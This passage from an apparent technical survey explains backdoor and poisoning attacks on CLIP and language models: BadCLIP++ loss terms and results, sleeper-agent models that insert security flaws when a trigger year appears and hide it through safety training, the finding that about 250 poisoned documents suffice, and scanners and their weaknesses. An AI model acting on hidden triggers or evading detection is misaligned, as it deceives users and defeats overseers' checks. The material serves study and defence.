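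The training-control route adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

total = ordinary loss + 0.008 · alignment + 0.1 · Σ F · (θ − θ₀)²

The alignment term is small when CLIP represents a triggered image and its altered caption similarly. The last term keeps each parameter θ close to its value before the attack, θ₀. The factor F is larger for parameters that matter more to ordinary tasks, so the attack mostly changes those that matter less.

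The table shows attack success rates in percent on ImageNet. CleanCLIP is a repair method that fine-tunes the model on clean pairs and adds a separate training objective to weaken the link between trigger and target.

| Attack | Before repair | After fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed captions, older trigger design | 63.2 | 51.4 | 24.0 |
| Full data design, ordinary loss | 98.9 | 93.4 | 81.1 |
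| With alignment term | 99.99 | 97.3 | 99.98 |
| With both terms | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 |

Controlling training raised the success rate of a well-designed data attack by only about one percentage point before repair, but by 19 points after CleanCLIP. Better data design had raised success after CleanCLIP from 24 to 81 percent, so most of the improvement didn't require control over training. Before repair, clean accuracy stayed between 58.5 and 58.9 percent in all four versions, compared with 59.7 percent for the original model.

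The data attack had an advantage in this test because the attacker designed the trigger on the same pretrained model the victim used. Liang and colleagues also applied the poisoned data, without the special losses, to four other models. Attack success ranged from 77 percent on UniCL to 99 percent on a different version of CLIP. As with COMBAT, poisoned data can transfer between models, but how well it transfers depends on which model the victim chooses.

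The paper also gives a theoretical reason why the backdoor might survive fine-tuning. Let a be the gradient of the backdoor loss and b that of the clean loss. After one small step of size η on clean data,

change in backdoor loss ≤ −η · (a · b) + ½ · κ · η² · ‖b‖²

where κ limits how sharply the backdoor loss curves. If a and b point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive, and a small enough step can't raise the backdoor loss. The attack tries to bring this about by placing triggered images close to real bananas. But the bound holds only near the poisoned model and under several assumptions, so it doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive long or aggressive retraining.

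According to the abstract, the attack's success rate stayed above 99.90 percent under nineteen defences, but the paper's results contradict this. The rate fell to 96.3 percent after one fine-tuning defence and to 97.1 percent under a defence used during training. Another defence, SafeCLIP, reduced the success rate to 0.4 percent, but it left even an unpoisoned model with only 21 percent clean accuracy. The attack succeeded 65 percent of the time with a printed trigger on real objects.

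### Backdoors in large language models

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when it was 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour.

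Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. This resembles near-miss training in WaNet, except that the defender supplied the near misses. The models' developers fully controlled training, but they planted these backdoors largely by fine-tuning on chosen examples, which a data supplier might also provide.

An attacker who can only publish web pages can poison only a tiny part of the data used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of this data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

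In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that a successful attack would make the model produce gibberish after the phrase.

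The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the successful attacks ended with increases of more than 200.

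They found the same pattern for two other behaviours. One was switching from English to German, which they tested by continuing to train an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. The other was answering harmful requests that the model would normally refuse, which they planted by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. With Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The models mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger. An exact phrase may be easier to distinguish from similar phrases than a slight warp is from similar warps.

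It is still unclear how long such backdoors last. The language-switching backdoor gradually weakened over more than 1,700 further training steps on clean text. Every version started with a success rate near 100 percent, but how fast it faded depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training. They cite earlier work in which gibberish backdoors survived two common kinds of post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but they had planted those backdoors after pretraining.

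### Is control over training still worth having?

If 250 documents are enough, an attacker who wants a simple behaviour after a fixed phrase has little reason to seek control over training. Even controlling the order of the examples may not help much. When Souly and colleagues put many poisoned examples in the same batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor, possibly because it has to learn it over multiple updates. Documents scattered at random through a large dataset already end up in different batches.

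But the behaviours in that study were simple, and it is unknown whether a more complicated one, such as an AI agent taking a harmful action only in a certain situation, would need more data. The model spinning results suggest that controlling training is more useful when the attacker has no ready-made examples of the desired output. The data-only version of that attack used about 80,000 examples and still had a weaker effect, although Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov didn't look for the smallest number that would work.

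Controlling training can also help a backdoor survive repair, which was the main effect of the extra losses in BadCLIP++. Malicious training code can reach private data too, as in the attack by Li, Zhou and colleagues. Both advantages hold however few documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor through public data.

### Scanners for language models

Many scanners for image classifiers assume that each input has one correct label and that the trigger changes it. A summariser has no single correct output to compare with. Neural Cleanse and similar methods also search for a trigger by adjusting pixels gradually, which they can't do with words.

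Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a scanner for spun models that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The defender inserts a candidate name into many test articles, measures how much the summaries change on average, and repeats this for other names. A name is suspicious if it changes the summaries far more than the others do. The test uses the same kind of anomaly index as Neural Cleanse, with a threshold of 2.24.

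They tested the scanner on three models with different slants, all triggered by the word "Twitter", using 40 company names as candidate triggers. It identified the trigger and flagged the model each time. "Facebook" also scored high on a spun model, probably because the model treats the two names as related. The scanner can find only triggers on the defender's list, so it works better for names of people and companies than for meaningless strings. It would help little against learned word substitution, where no single word is the trigger.

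Liang and colleagues tested three scanners that examine image-text models for backdoors. They flagged models backdoored with WaNet in 50 to 70 percent of cases, models backdoored with BadCLIP++ in 10 to 30 percent, and clean models in 0 to 10 percent. A negative result from any of these scanners is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

Xu and Parhi list attacks through low-rank adapters, which people often share instead of a full fine-tuned model. A scan of the original model would miss a backdoor in an adapter added later, so the defender has to test the model and adapter together.

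### Which findings carry over from small image classifiers?

The table compares findings from the image experiments with the closest tests on language and image-text models. The last column lists questions those tests leave open.

| Finding on image classifiers | Closest test on other models | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| A small amount of poisoned data is enough | Confirmed for simple behaviours in language models of up to 13 billion parameters | Complex behaviours, and survival through full safety training |
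| A trigger and a classifier can learn together | Confirmed for BERT text classifiers | Large models that generate text |
| Near misses make the trigger more specific | Used in language models for triggers split across a prompt | Whether they help evade scanners for language models |
| MGDA can balance the losses without a search | Confirmed for a summariser with 140 million parameters | A blind attack that changes a large language model's answers |
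| Extra losses can hide a backdoor in the latent representation | BadCLIP++ models were harder to detect than most others | The same losses in large language models |
| Faint changes to an image can act as a trigger | INACTIVE, an attack with such triggers, succeeded on 92 percent of images with CLIP, but on 16 percent after CleanCLIP | LIRA itself, and triggers in saved image files |
| Fine-tuning often removes WaNet | On CLIP, it cut WaNet's success from 98 to 32 percent, and CleanCLIP cut it to 14 percent | Whether WaNet's noise mode changes this |
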